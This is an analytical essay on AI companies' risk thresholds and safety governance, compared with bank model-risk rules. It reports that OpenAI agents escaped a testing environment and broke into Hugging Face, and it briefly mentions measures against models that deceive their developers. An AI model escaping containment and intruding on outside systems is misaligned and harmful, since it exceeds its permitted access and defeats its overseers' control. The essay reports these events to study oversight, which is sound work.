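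In its revision of 8 July 2026, Anthropic clarified its threshold for AI research. One way to cross it is for AI to double the pace of AI progress, but a model would not cross it if overall progress stayed constant, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. For example, if the pace without AI had halved because easy discoveries were running out, a model that doubled it would only restore the earlier pace and would not cross the threshold. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which a constant pace would not indicate. It also admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

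This resembles a change of model, because it alters what Anthropic measures. It matters because Anthropic may be close to the threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have treated the threshold as crossed. METR's estimate is not directly comparable to the threshold, since faster research may not improve model capabilities at the same rate.

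Anthropic has been open about both rewordings, which have their own sections in its *Risk Report* (2026). Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, because otherwise they would never adopt strict ones. But he argues that they should need much better reasons to do so when a model is waiting for release, and should sometimes honor a threshold even when it seems pointless. He expects companies to rewrite a threshold that a harmless model crosses, and to act on obvious danger even if no model has crossed one. If he is right, the judgment of the people who apply a threshold is better evidence of a company's risk appetite than the written threshold is.

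### OpenAI and the provision on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of 15 April 2025 replaced a version from 2023. It tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The old version also covered persuasion, and its highest level described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5 with a "medium" rating for persuasion, one level below the rating that would have blocked its release.

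OpenAI dropped the category because persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, finds this reason unconvincing, though he agrees that much of the response to persuasive AI has to come from society. The change resembles reclassification, because the models stayed the same but OpenAI no longer counted one of their dangers. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation that September.

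*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical forum post, praises the new framework's clearer structure and its coverage of models used inside the company. But it objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

The April 2025 version also lets OpenAI adjust its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), a news story, links the update to growing pressure to release models quickly. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI had a practical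 reason to think about this, because it had said in February 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices make known biological weapons, which would require stronger safeguards.

The provision is probably still in force. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, and in August it applied the framework to a new model. This evidence is indirect, since OpenAI could have changed the provision while keeping the framework.

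If OpenAI used the provision, it would be raising a limit, but under a rule it had published in advance, which is better than changing the limit quietly. The argument for the provision is that a safeguard achieves little if an attacker can use another company's model. The danger is that every company can make this argument. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and releasing either without safeguards would lead to one extra attack in a century. Once one company has done so, the other can truthfully argue that removing its own safeguards adds almost no risk. If both then keep their safeguards off, neither can lower the risk much by restoring only its own.

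If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises in its policy to make a serious effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

### Google DeepMind's extra levels

Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, set "critical capability levels" for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research, according to the entry *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) in AGORA, a database of AI policies. The second version, in February 2025, added measures against models that deceive their developers.

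In the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published on 22 September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest handling. Sharper definitions can raise the threshold, because milder versions of a danger may no longer qualify. Earlier that year, the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an early-warning level for cyberattacks, but not the critical level. It also says it applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level.

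The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), appeared on 17 April and partly answers this concern. It adds *tracked capability levels* in some areas, alongside the critical ones. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, considers them an improvement but criticizes the framework's thin section on governance and its reliance on internal judgment. The new levels are similar to the warning levels that banks set below a risk limit. They give the company more to watch for, unlike the ways to end a breach without reducing risk.

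### The Mythos 5.2 judgment

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while only vetted organizations can use Mythos. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons.

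Mowshowitz quotes evidence from an exercise in which people used Mythos 5.2 on two research scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. Each scenario had 16 participants, and 13 in the first and 14 in the second said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. However, no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered.

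Mowshowitz agrees that the model had probably not crossed the threshold, but asks what result would have changed Anthropic's mind. Each model does modestly better than the last, and he doubts that the method would detect a sudden jump in advance. This is a serious weakness. A feasibility score of 3 seems low, but unless someone decides beforehand whether 5 or 7 would be too high, it is easy to compare each score with the previous one and conclude that little has changed.

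Anthropic had also expressed doubt about earlier versions. In September, it judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 was below the threshold. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an independent assessment, found that this judgment depended mostly on the model's failures of strategic judgment and expert-level thinking in trials with people. These failures are good evidence about the model in those trials, but a better way of using it might overcome some of them.

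A company also has to decide how likely it must be that a model has crossed a threshold before it acts. By the formula for decision thresholds, a company that sees a 10% chance of a crossing should act as if it has happened, provided that missing a real crossing is more than nine times as bad as adding safeguards needlessly. OpenAI took this kind of cautious approach in August, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then an upcoming model, had reached its critical level for cyberattacks. Anthropic's practice is more cautious than its verdicts suggest, because it keeps biology safeguards on Fable even though it judges the model to be below CB-2.

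Those safeguards can change without any model crossing a threshold. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85%. The model still blocked requests in fields such as virology and toxicology. Most of the newly permitted requests were presumably harmless, since far more people study biology than plan attacks. But Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* warns that sophisticated attackers disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. The 85% figure doesn't show how many more dangerous requests get through, which an outsider would need to know to judge the change.

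### How competition and revenue could matter

If a company finds that a model has crossed a threshold, it may have to delay the release or limit who can buy the model while rivals keep selling theirs. In September, WDBO, an American broadcaster, reported that Anthropic planned to offer shares to the public in the fall, which would make a delay more awkward. Wanting to release quickly can also lead a company to make its safeguards more cautious. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic explained that it had set Fable 5's filters to block some harmless requests so that it could release the model "both safely and quickly".

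Companies also have commercial reasons for caution, since an attack traced to one of their models could ruin them. They have also made some sacrifices. Anthropic restricts who can use Mythos, and OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra before it had to persuade anyone that the model was safe. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes both companies, wrote in August that their release decisions so far seemed good given what they knew.

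The timing of a single revision is weak evidence of commercial influence. Anthropic released at least five major models between 28 May and 9 November 2026, or about one every six weeks. At that pace, a revision on a randomly chosen date has a one in three chance of falling within the two weeks before a release. The evidence would be stronger if revisions that loosen a threshold tended to come shortly before a release that needed them, while revisions that tighten one came at any time, because chance would not easily explain that pattern.

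Researchers could also borrow the method of the German bank study, which compared estimates that determined capital with estimates that did not. Anthropic has an internal model, Model 2, that it does not plan to sell. If the company judged such models to have crossed a capability threshold more often than models awaiting release with the same test results, commercial pressure would be a likely reason. The comparison would have to be limited to capability, because a model with few users may pose less risk. It would also need many more models than any company has assessed so far.

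Internal records would be the most direct evidence, as they were at JPMorgan. They could show which wordings and tests staff rejected, whether they repeated alarming tests more often than reassuring ones, and whether anyone mentioned the launch date when discussing the result.

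## Independent review inside the institution

Outsiders usually learn about a risky setting only after it has caused harm or when the company chooses to publish it. Colleagues of the people who chose the setting can question it earlier and see which alternatives were available. American bank supervisors issued detailed instructions for this kind of internal review in April 2011, and in April 2026 they replaced them with shorter, looser ones that leave out the newest kinds of AI.

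### Model risk management in 2011

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7, defines a model as a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into estimates. The inputs can be expert judgment as long as the output is quantitative. Value-at-risk calculations, default estimates and fraud scores are all models under this definition. Model risk arises mainly when a model is wrong or when people use a sound model for something it doesn't suit, such as a new product.

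A bank first needs to know which models it has, so under SR 11-7 somebody keeps an inventory of every model the bank uses, is developing or has recently retired. The inventory lists each model's purpose, any restrictions on its use, the people responsible for it and any exceptions to the bank's policies.

People with no stake in the model then validate it, normally before the bank starts using it. They first assess its *conceptual soundness* by checking its design, data and assumptions, comparing it with alternatives, and changing the inputs to see how much the output changes. For VaR, changing the inputs would show how much the figure depends on the choice of price history.

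After the bank starts using the model, *ongoing monitoring* checks whether it still works as markets and customers change. Reviewers confirm that nobody has altered the code without approval, and they study overrides, the cases where staff ignore or change the model's output. If staff often overrule a model and turn out to be right, the model probably needs revision. *Outcomes analysis* compares the model's estimates with what happened, as backtesting does for VaR. When a bank adjusts a model, it should compare the old and new versions against the same actual outcomes.

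Under SR 11-7, banks should also review every model at least once a year. If validation finds significant deficiencies, the bank should not use the model, or use it only under very tight constraints, until the deficiencies are fixed.

JPMorgan adopted its new VaR model nine months after the agencies published these instructions. The bank had the procedure and at least some of the skill it needed. But its reviewers rushed the approval, and either could not or would not delay a model that the business wanted.

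### Effective challenge

SR 11-7 uses the term *effective challenge* for review that leads to changes. Reviewers need the competence to find a model's flaws, incentives to report them, and enough influence to get the model changed. A bank can strengthen the incentives by separating reviewers from developers and by basing reviewers' pay on the quality of their criticism. Influence comes from formal authority, rank and the support of senior managers.

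Reviewers must notice flaws and report them, and managers must fix them, so improving a step that already works well may achieve little. Suppose a bank's reviewers notice 80% of its serious model flaws and report 90% of those, and managers fix half of the reported flaws. The bank then fixes 36% of its serious model flaws. Training reviewers to notice 95% would raise that to only 43%, but if managers fixed 90% of the reported flaws, it would rise to 65%.

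The people who use a model can't replace independent reviewers. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned that users are less likely to question a result that benefits them, and may believe a model is safe simply because its results look good for the business. JPMorgan's traders and their managers behaved this way when one measure of their risk halved and another tripled.

The agencies also suggested judging reviewers' influence by whether they can point to cases in which the bank changed a model, or stopped using it in some way, because of their work. If reviews never lead to changes, the bank may have excellent models, but more likely the reviewers have little power.

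SR 11-7 requires business managers to document the information that led them to select a particular model, which helps a reviewer examine how they chose among defensible estimates. If the managers also kept the estimates they rejected, the reviewer could see whether they had simply picked the lowest one.

### Do stronger risk functions reduce risk?

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2010) tests whether banks with more powerful risk managers took less risk. It combines hand-collected data on the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies into a Risk Management Index. A bank scores higher if, for example, its chief risk officer is a senior executive whose pay is high relative to the chief executive's, and if the board's risk committee is experienced and meets often.

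According to Ellul and Yerramilli, banks with a high index in 2006 held fewer of the privately issued mortgage securities that caused many of the losses in the financial crisis. This difference in holdings matters because a risk department could also make a bank look safer just by producing lower estimates of its risk. In the 2013 version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, which covers 1995 to 2010, banks with a higher index in one year had lower tail risk and a higher return on assets in the next.

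A cautious board might both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous securities, so the officer may not be the reason the bank took less risk. Ellul and Yerramilli allowed for lasting differences between banks, and used a statistical method meant to handle the possibility that a bank's risk also affects its controls. Their result held with both, but neither rules out that a change in a bank's attitude to risk altered its controls and its positions together. The index also measures rank, pay and committee meetings, but not whether anyone listened to the risk officer.

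These posts may therefore achieve less at banks that are forced by law to create them than at banks that create them willingly. After the crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required large American banks to have a risk committee and a chief risk officer. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk* treats that law as a natural experiment and notes that banks might comply but regard the posts as "nothing more than a nuisance". *Risk governance*, another study of American banks, found that banks performed better if their boards adopted risk appetite practices after regulators intervened, but this too is an association and may not be causal.

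The evidence makes it fairly likely that strong internal review reduces risk when the bank's leaders want it to. The evidence on whether a rule can make leaders support it is much weaker.

### The 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It issued the new guidance jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and supervises many smaller banks.

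| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | All that the agencies supervise, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Consequence of not following it | Agencies describe its contents as supervisory expectations | No supervisory criticism |
| Simple calculations and rules | No general exclusion, and a warning that spreadsheets are "particularly prone to model risk" | Excludes simple arithmetic, and fixed rules without statistical, economic or financial theory behind them |
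| Use before validation | If validation isn't feasible, for example because data are lacking | Also in cases of "urgent business need" |
| Regular review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Internal audit | Should assess the whole system | Assesses it where the bank gives it that role |
| Generative AI and AI agents | Not mentioned | Out of scope |

Some of these changes are smaller than they look. A smaller bank may still fall under SR 26-2 if it relies heavily on complex models. Supervisors can still act against a bank if its poor management of model risk breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) makes this clearer by adding the word "alone" to the statement that non-compliance brings no criticism.

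SR 11-7 also allowed some use before validation, but control staff who granted a temporary exception were supposed to set limits, such as a timeline for finishing the validation. SR 26-2 still calls for extra controls and for warning the people affected, but not for a timeline. An urgent business need is also a much easier reason to find, and JPMorgan's office could have claimed one in January 2012.

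SR 26-2 keeps *effective challenge* and its requirements of expertise, independence and standing. It drops the passages about linking reviewers' pay to the quality of their criticism, and the quality of validation now depends on the rigor of the review "rather than on organizational structure". This is partly reasonable, since a separate department can still be timid, as JPMorgan's review group was, but reporting lines are much easier to check than rigor.

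The promise of no supervisory criticism probably weakens internal reviewers most. Before, a reviewer could rely on examiners' authority by telling a manager that they would object to an unvalidated model. Now the reviewer has to argue that the model is unsafe, which is harder to prove.

The agencies had reasonable grounds for some of this. They cited fifteen years of supervisory experience, comments from banks and advances in modelling. Models differ greatly in the harm they can do, and a reviewer who spends a week each year on a harmless one has less time for a dangerous one. In a 2025 comment to the government, the Consumer Bankers Association (CBA) asked for a "risk-based and innovation-centric approach" to managing model risk and for clarification of how the existing guidance applied to AI. The agencies adopted much of that approach but did not clarify how the guidance applied to generative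 AI and agents. They said only that these are "novel and rapidly evolving" and that a bank's general risk management and governance practices should guide its controls for them.

That is a weak reason to exclude them. Both versions of the guidance consist mostly of principles, and both call for more care when a model is complex or its assumptions are uncertain. A bank can't see inside a language model it rents from an AI company, but the agencies already advised banks to rely more on testing and comparing results when they use models bought from outside. The better argument for exclusion is that detailed validation methods designed for credit scores might suit a language model badly, and banks could spend their effort on paperwork from which they learn little.

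Two American Banker pieces disagree about the effect. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers must now work out for themselves how to handle AI, especially agents. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* replies that existing expectations and other regulations still apply, and that more guidance is coming. It also says the new guidance recognizes the risk of not using models, whereas the old guidance was about the risk of using bad ones. Both views can be right, since careful banks still have plenty of reasons to review their agents even though careless ones are no longer specifically told to.

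The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) leaves the newest AI systems to each bank's judgment. It says the agencies plan to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. Such a request gathers comments but sets no rules. The Federal Reserve, the OCC, the FDIC and two other agencies had made a similar request five years earlier, in 2021, which asked about suitable governance and controls for AI.

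### A fraud score and a refund agent

Suppose a bank blocks a card payment when a statistical model estimates the chance of fraud at above 90%. The bank also has a customer service agent, built on a language model, that can refund disputed fees of up to $100 without anyone's approval.

The fraud score is clearly a model under both SR 11-7 and SR 26-2, which still covers AI that is neither generative nor agentic. Reviewers would check whether the scores are calibrated and how often staff release blocked payments.

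It is harder to say whether independent review covers the threshold. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.75 means treating a wrongly blocked payment as three times as bad as a missed fraud, rather than nine times. A reviewer could find the model accurate at either setting, because validation tests the estimate, not the value judgment behind the threshold. SR 11-7 comes closest to covering that judgment where it calls for banks to set standards for acceptable error and for directors to keep model risk within their tolerance. But neither version requires anyone to state how many honest customers the bank is willing to inconvenience for each fraud it stops.

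Under SR 26-2, the bank might argue that the threshold falls outside the guidance because "block anything above 0.9" is a fixed rule. That argument is weak if analysts used statistical theory to calculate the threshold from the costs of the two errors. It is stronger if a manager chose 0.9 by intuition. This reading of the guidance would therefore reduce review of the thresholds that were chosen with the least analysis.

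The agent's $100 limit is also a risk parameter. Suppose the agent gets 2,000 unjustified requests a month and grants 5% of them, at an average of $60. It then wrongly pays out $6,000 each month. Suppose a manager raises the limit to $1,000 to shorten the queue, and the average unjustified payment rises to $400. With the same language model and error rate, the monthly loss becomes $40,000, even before dishonest customers hear about the new limit.

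SR 11-7 may not have covered such an agent, because it defined models as producing quantitative estimates, and the agent mainly produces text and actions. However, a footnote called for "a rigorous control process" for more qualitative methods outside the definition. A bank that treated the agent as a model would have had its reviewers test a sample of refunds and monitor the $100 limit as a restriction on use. SR 26-2 explicitly excludes the agent and probably excludes the limit because it is a fixed rule, so only the bank's general practices apply to either. The bank could solve much of the problem by adding columns to its model inventory for the current threshold or limit, who approved it, when it last changed, and how many errors of each kind it produced.

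Other countries' supervisors define models more broadly. *Guideline E-23* (2025), from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, includes AI and machine learning methods that process input data to generate results. The refund agent would count as a model when the guideline takes effect in May 2027. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, included models with qualitative outputs in its *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023). It also asked banks to consider applying the principles to complex fixed rules that materially affect decisions. The principles were aimed at banks with permission to calculate capital with their own models, so they apply more narrowly than Canada's guideline. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk that cover both generative AI and agents. These examples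 suggest that the American agencies could have included fast-changing technology without writing detailed technical rules for it.

### Reviewers at AI companies

AI companies can adopt the same methods, and Jonas Schuett's *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023) describes how. In this scheme, which many large companies use, the first line is the people who create a risk and manage it from day to day, such as researchers and product teams. The second line is specialists in risk and compliance who advise and challenge them. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports directly to the board.

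In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, Schuett argues that auditors could find ineffective practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. He also warns that audits slow work down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the auditors may not be good enough to spot bad practices. The last problem is serious at an AI company, where the people who built a new model usually understand it best.

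Competence is probably less of a problem at these companies than incentives and influence. Their safety researchers are highly skilled, but many help build the safeguards they later assess, which mixes the first line of defence with the second. Many also own shares in the company, so they lose money if a delay lowers its value. Many bank staff own shares in their employer too, but a bank's share price seldom depends so much on a single release.

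OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is part of the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. The committee can require safeguards and halt a release, according to a review by Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring. When OpenAI's board makes decisions about safety, it may consider only the company's mission, not its shareholders' financial interests. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its questions had delayed others, and that nobody had pushed back.

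This counts as evidence of influence under the test in SR 11-7. But a company could easily agree to a delay if it already planned to postpone the launch, so the evidence would be stronger if OpenAI disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long and what changed as a result.

Not For Private Gain also points to weaknesses. The committee's members are part-time directors, and there is no public evidence that they have their own staff. As of September, Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the company's board. An agreement with state attorneys general requires a second such director within a year of the October 2025 restructuring. Two directors who joined both boards run companies that are major OpenAI customers.

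An incident in the summer of 2026 shows why a senior committee also needs good information from staff. OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 27 June, staff had linked suspicious agent activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed its evaluations three days later, and on 21 July it disclosed the break-in. It isn't publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. The power to halt releases would have helped little, because the danger arose during testing and the people who saw the signs did not think them serious enough to stop work.

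Internal audit could narrow this gap by checking which incidents reach the board. A rule could narrow it with less effort, for example by requiring staff to tell the committee whenever an agent leaves its testing environment. Staff would not have to judge in the middle of an incident whether it is important enough to report.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had let METR and another research organization examine its internal records of the incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for that work.

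NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports both sides' accounts. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much" to outside safety organizations. He said he had never shared the company's intellectual property, and called the reason a pretext. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, without giving details or putting anything in writing. Wang wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had received access to the inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it.

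OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The company also said it can't do its work "without a high degree of trust", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

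These accounts contradict each other less than they seem to. The researchers may have broken an information rule that OpenAI enforces on everyone, or OpenAI may have applied a vague rule strictly because it disliked what they were doing. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. A company has good reason to protect such details, particularly after a series of security failures. But someone investigating a break-in may need to discuss them. It isn't publicly known what the researchers shared or whether anyone had authorized it.

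The fact that two of the three had investigated the break-in is also weak evidence. Staff who handle sensitive records and talk to outsiders every week have many more chances than most of their colleagues to break a rule about information, so the overlap is less surprising than it would be if OpenAI had chosen people at random.

Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, who says California law protects whistleblowers who go to the government, the police or their own company, but not those who disclose information to private organizations or the press. Bullock thinks the law probably shouldn't protect such disclosures, and he withheld judgment on the dismissals. If he is right about the law, a researcher whose job includes talking to an outside evaluator depends on the employer's view of which disclosures are part of the job.

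Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that when current and former employees called for better protection of AI whistleblowers in 2024, OpenAI pointed to its anonymous hotline and its safety committee. A hotline helps people report problems in secret, but reviewers usually have to argue openly with the people whose work they review.

In their letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the researchers warned that the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from speaking freely. Nobody has published evidence that measures this effect, and the three researchers have an interest in claiming it. But it is plausible even if OpenAI was entirely justified, because colleagues who don't know which act led to a dismissal may avoid anything similar to what might have caused it. In the earlier example, if reviewers reported only 45% of the flaws they noticed instead of 90%, the share of flaws that gets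 fixed would fall from 36% to 18%, even if the reviewers' skill and formal authority stayed the same.

An investigator could look into whether safety work played a part in these dismissals by comparing them with OpenAI's treatment of other employees who broke the same rules for ordinary commercial reasons, such as sharing technical details with a supplier. The researchers' account would be much more credible if those employees got a warning, and OpenAI's would be much more credible if they also lost their jobs.

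OpenAI could also let its safety committee review any dismissal of a safety researcher before it takes effect. Companies often protect their chief internal auditor similarly by giving the board the final say over removal. If managers needed to act quickly against someone who leaks secrets, they could suspend that person's access at once and give the committee a week to examine the evidence. To do this well, the committee would need its own staff, and the company would have to give its reasons for the dismissal in writing.

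## Disclosure, outside checks and personal accountability

Employees who review a risky setting depend on the company for their jobs and their access to information. Outsiders are more independent but see much less. Most of the evidence on how to let outsiders see more comes from banks, and the newest AI laws borrow several methods from bank regulation.

### Published figures

Large banks publish their value-at-risk (VaR), the number of days on which losses exceeded it, and some features of their models. Researchers could hardly have studied strategic modelling without this information. Mariathasan and colleagues worked entirely from public financial reports and chose their 17 banks partly because they disclosed the necessary details consistently, so the study would have left out a bank that published less.

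Even so, published figures seldom show whether a bank is safe or just has a lenient model. The Basel Committee's *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (2013) concluded that banks' disclosures were too poor for investors to tell how much of the variation in risk-weighted assets reflected real differences in risk. Supervisors made the variation harder to interpret by raising some banks' capital multipliers, usually without announcing it. JPMorgan's published VaR in April 2012 was similarly misleading because the bank didn't mention that it had changed the model. Readers can compare a risk figure with last year's only if the company also publishes changes in how it calculates the figure.

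Publishing exceptions also does little if the penalty for having them is weak. Sizova studied the exceptions and model revisions that 19 banks reported from 2002 to 2016, and concluded that the surcharges for exceptions gave banks only a weak incentive to improve their models. After US regulators changed the rules in 2013 to capture market risk better, American banks reported less risk and had more exceptions. The latest Basel rules halve the surcharges, which Sizova criticizes, but they also halve the basic multiplier, from 3 to 1.5, so the surcharge is still the same share of the requirement.

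An AI company could publish its decision thresholds, its error rates and the date of each change. Publishing some settings would help fraudsters, which is the usual objection to disclosure. If a bank announced that its software refunds disputed fees of up to $250 without human review, it would soon receive many claims just under that limit. Knowing that an advertising platform bans accounts at a fraud score of 0.95 is less useful to scammers because they can't see their scores, though someone with hundreds of accounts can find out by trial and error what gets through. The objection hardly applies to a face-match threshold, since knowing the number doesn't help offenders alter their faces.

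Where publishing the exact setting poses a real danger, the company can give it to a regulator and publish only the error rates, which are more useful to most people. A customer gains little from knowing that a threshold is 0.95, but might want to know that the company lets nine in ten scammers keep advertising.

### The same test for every company

The Basel Committee asked banks to calculate the risk of identical hypothetical portfolios, to separate a model's leniency from a bank's actual risk. Its *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) gives the results for 17 banks. For the two most diversified portfolios, the standard deviation of the implied capital requirements was 24 to 30% of the average.

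The committee then recalculated VaR using the same length of price history, method of reaching a ten-day figure and way of picking the percentile. That removed about a third of the variation. The rest came from differences in the daily gains and losses that banks calculated for the same positions. Banks also differed in how much they reduced their risk estimates for diversification. On the largest portfolio, one bank's model cut the sum of the separate risks by 60% and another's by 87%, so the first left about three times as much of the sum as the second.

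The European Banking Authority (EBA) runs a similar exercise every year, and its *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) covers 43 banks. The exercise measures disagreement by dividing the difference between the upper-quartile and lower-quartile banks' figures by their sum. The average for VaR was 14%, so the upper-quartile bank reported roughly a third more risk than the lower-quartile bank for the same portfolio. In 2021 the average was 27%, equivalent to a gap of about 74%. The improvement is smaller compared with 2020, when the average was 18%. Banks still disagree much more about the risk of defaults and downgrades, where the upper-quartile figure is about two and a half times the lower-quartile one.

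National supervisors receive a list of the outliers and ask those banks for an explanation. Most of the explanations have been satisfactory. Some differences come from misunderstandings. For example, disagreement about the value of currency positions fell from 19% to 3% after the EBA clarified how banks should record one type of contract.

Common tests can't detect a mistake that all the banks share. A company that can recognize the test can also behave differently during it, as Volkswagen did when it programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions under test conditions.

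Common tests would suit AI products, because they reveal a company's implied risk appetite without revealing its settings. A regulator could submit the same 2,000 invented advertisers to every large platform, half of them modelled on known scams, and publish how many scams and how many honest firms each platform banned. It would need new cases each year, submitted through ordinary accounts so that the platforms could not recognize them.

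### Floors under the model

A floor limits how much a company can gain from a lenient model, whether or not anyone detects the leniency. Under the Basel *output floor*, a bank that calculates risk-weighted assets with its own models must count at least 72.5% of what the standard method gives. If the standard method gives $100 billion, the bank must count at least $72.5 billion, even if its own models give less.

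| Bank | Accurate figure | Bank's own figure | Figure used for capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: safe loans, accurate model | $50 billion | $50 billion | $72.5 billion |
| B: risky loans, very lenient model | $90 billion | $60 billion | $72.5 billion |
| C: risky loans, slightly lenient model | $90 billion | $75 billion | $75 billion |

The floor removes more than a third of Bank B's understatement without B's supervisor having to prove the model wrong. It has no effect on Bank C, and it makes Bank A hold capital for risk that A doesn't have.

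Bankers who object that floors reduce the effect of accurate models are therefore right about Bank A. The floor might even make A less safe, because A could replace some of its loans with riskier ones in the same standard category without holding more capital. A lower floor would be fairer to A but more generous to B, so regulators have to decide which error is worse. The case for a floor is strongest where lenient models are common and hard to detect, as the German loan data suggest they were.

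A floor also has to rest on something the company can't adjust. For portfolios like the tranches JPMorgan traded, the Basel rules once used a floor that banks calculated partly with their own models. In the Basel Committee's tests, that floor varied more between banks than any of the modelled figures it was supposed to limit.

For an AI agent, a floor would be a fixed rule that no score can override. For example, the agent might have to ask before deleting any backup, even if a classifier rates the deletion as safe. Always asking would be wasteful for most actions, but it makes sense for rare ones that nobody can undo.

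### Named managers

Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016, sets out in advance who must answer for a failure. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map of how these fit together. When a bank breaks a rule, regulators can penalize the manager responsible for the area involved if they can show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Since 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority has also asked banks to put a named senior manager in charge of model risk management.

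A manager in that position has a personal reason to ask why a risk figure has suddenly halved. But the name on the map doesn't show how much risk the manager has accepted, and a senior manager may never hear that an engineer has changed a threshold. The regime may also encourage managers to collect paperwork to defend themselves.

Regulators have imposed few penalties under the regime, but one concerned technology. In 2018, TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system that failed, and many could not use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure that a supplier was ready. TSB had already paid fines of £48.65 million. In the authority's 2020 review of the regime, most of the firms surveyed said it had improved behavior, but they were answering the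 body that supervises them. Neither the fine nor the survey shows whether managers now choose safer settings.

### A hiring law that employers could decide did not apply

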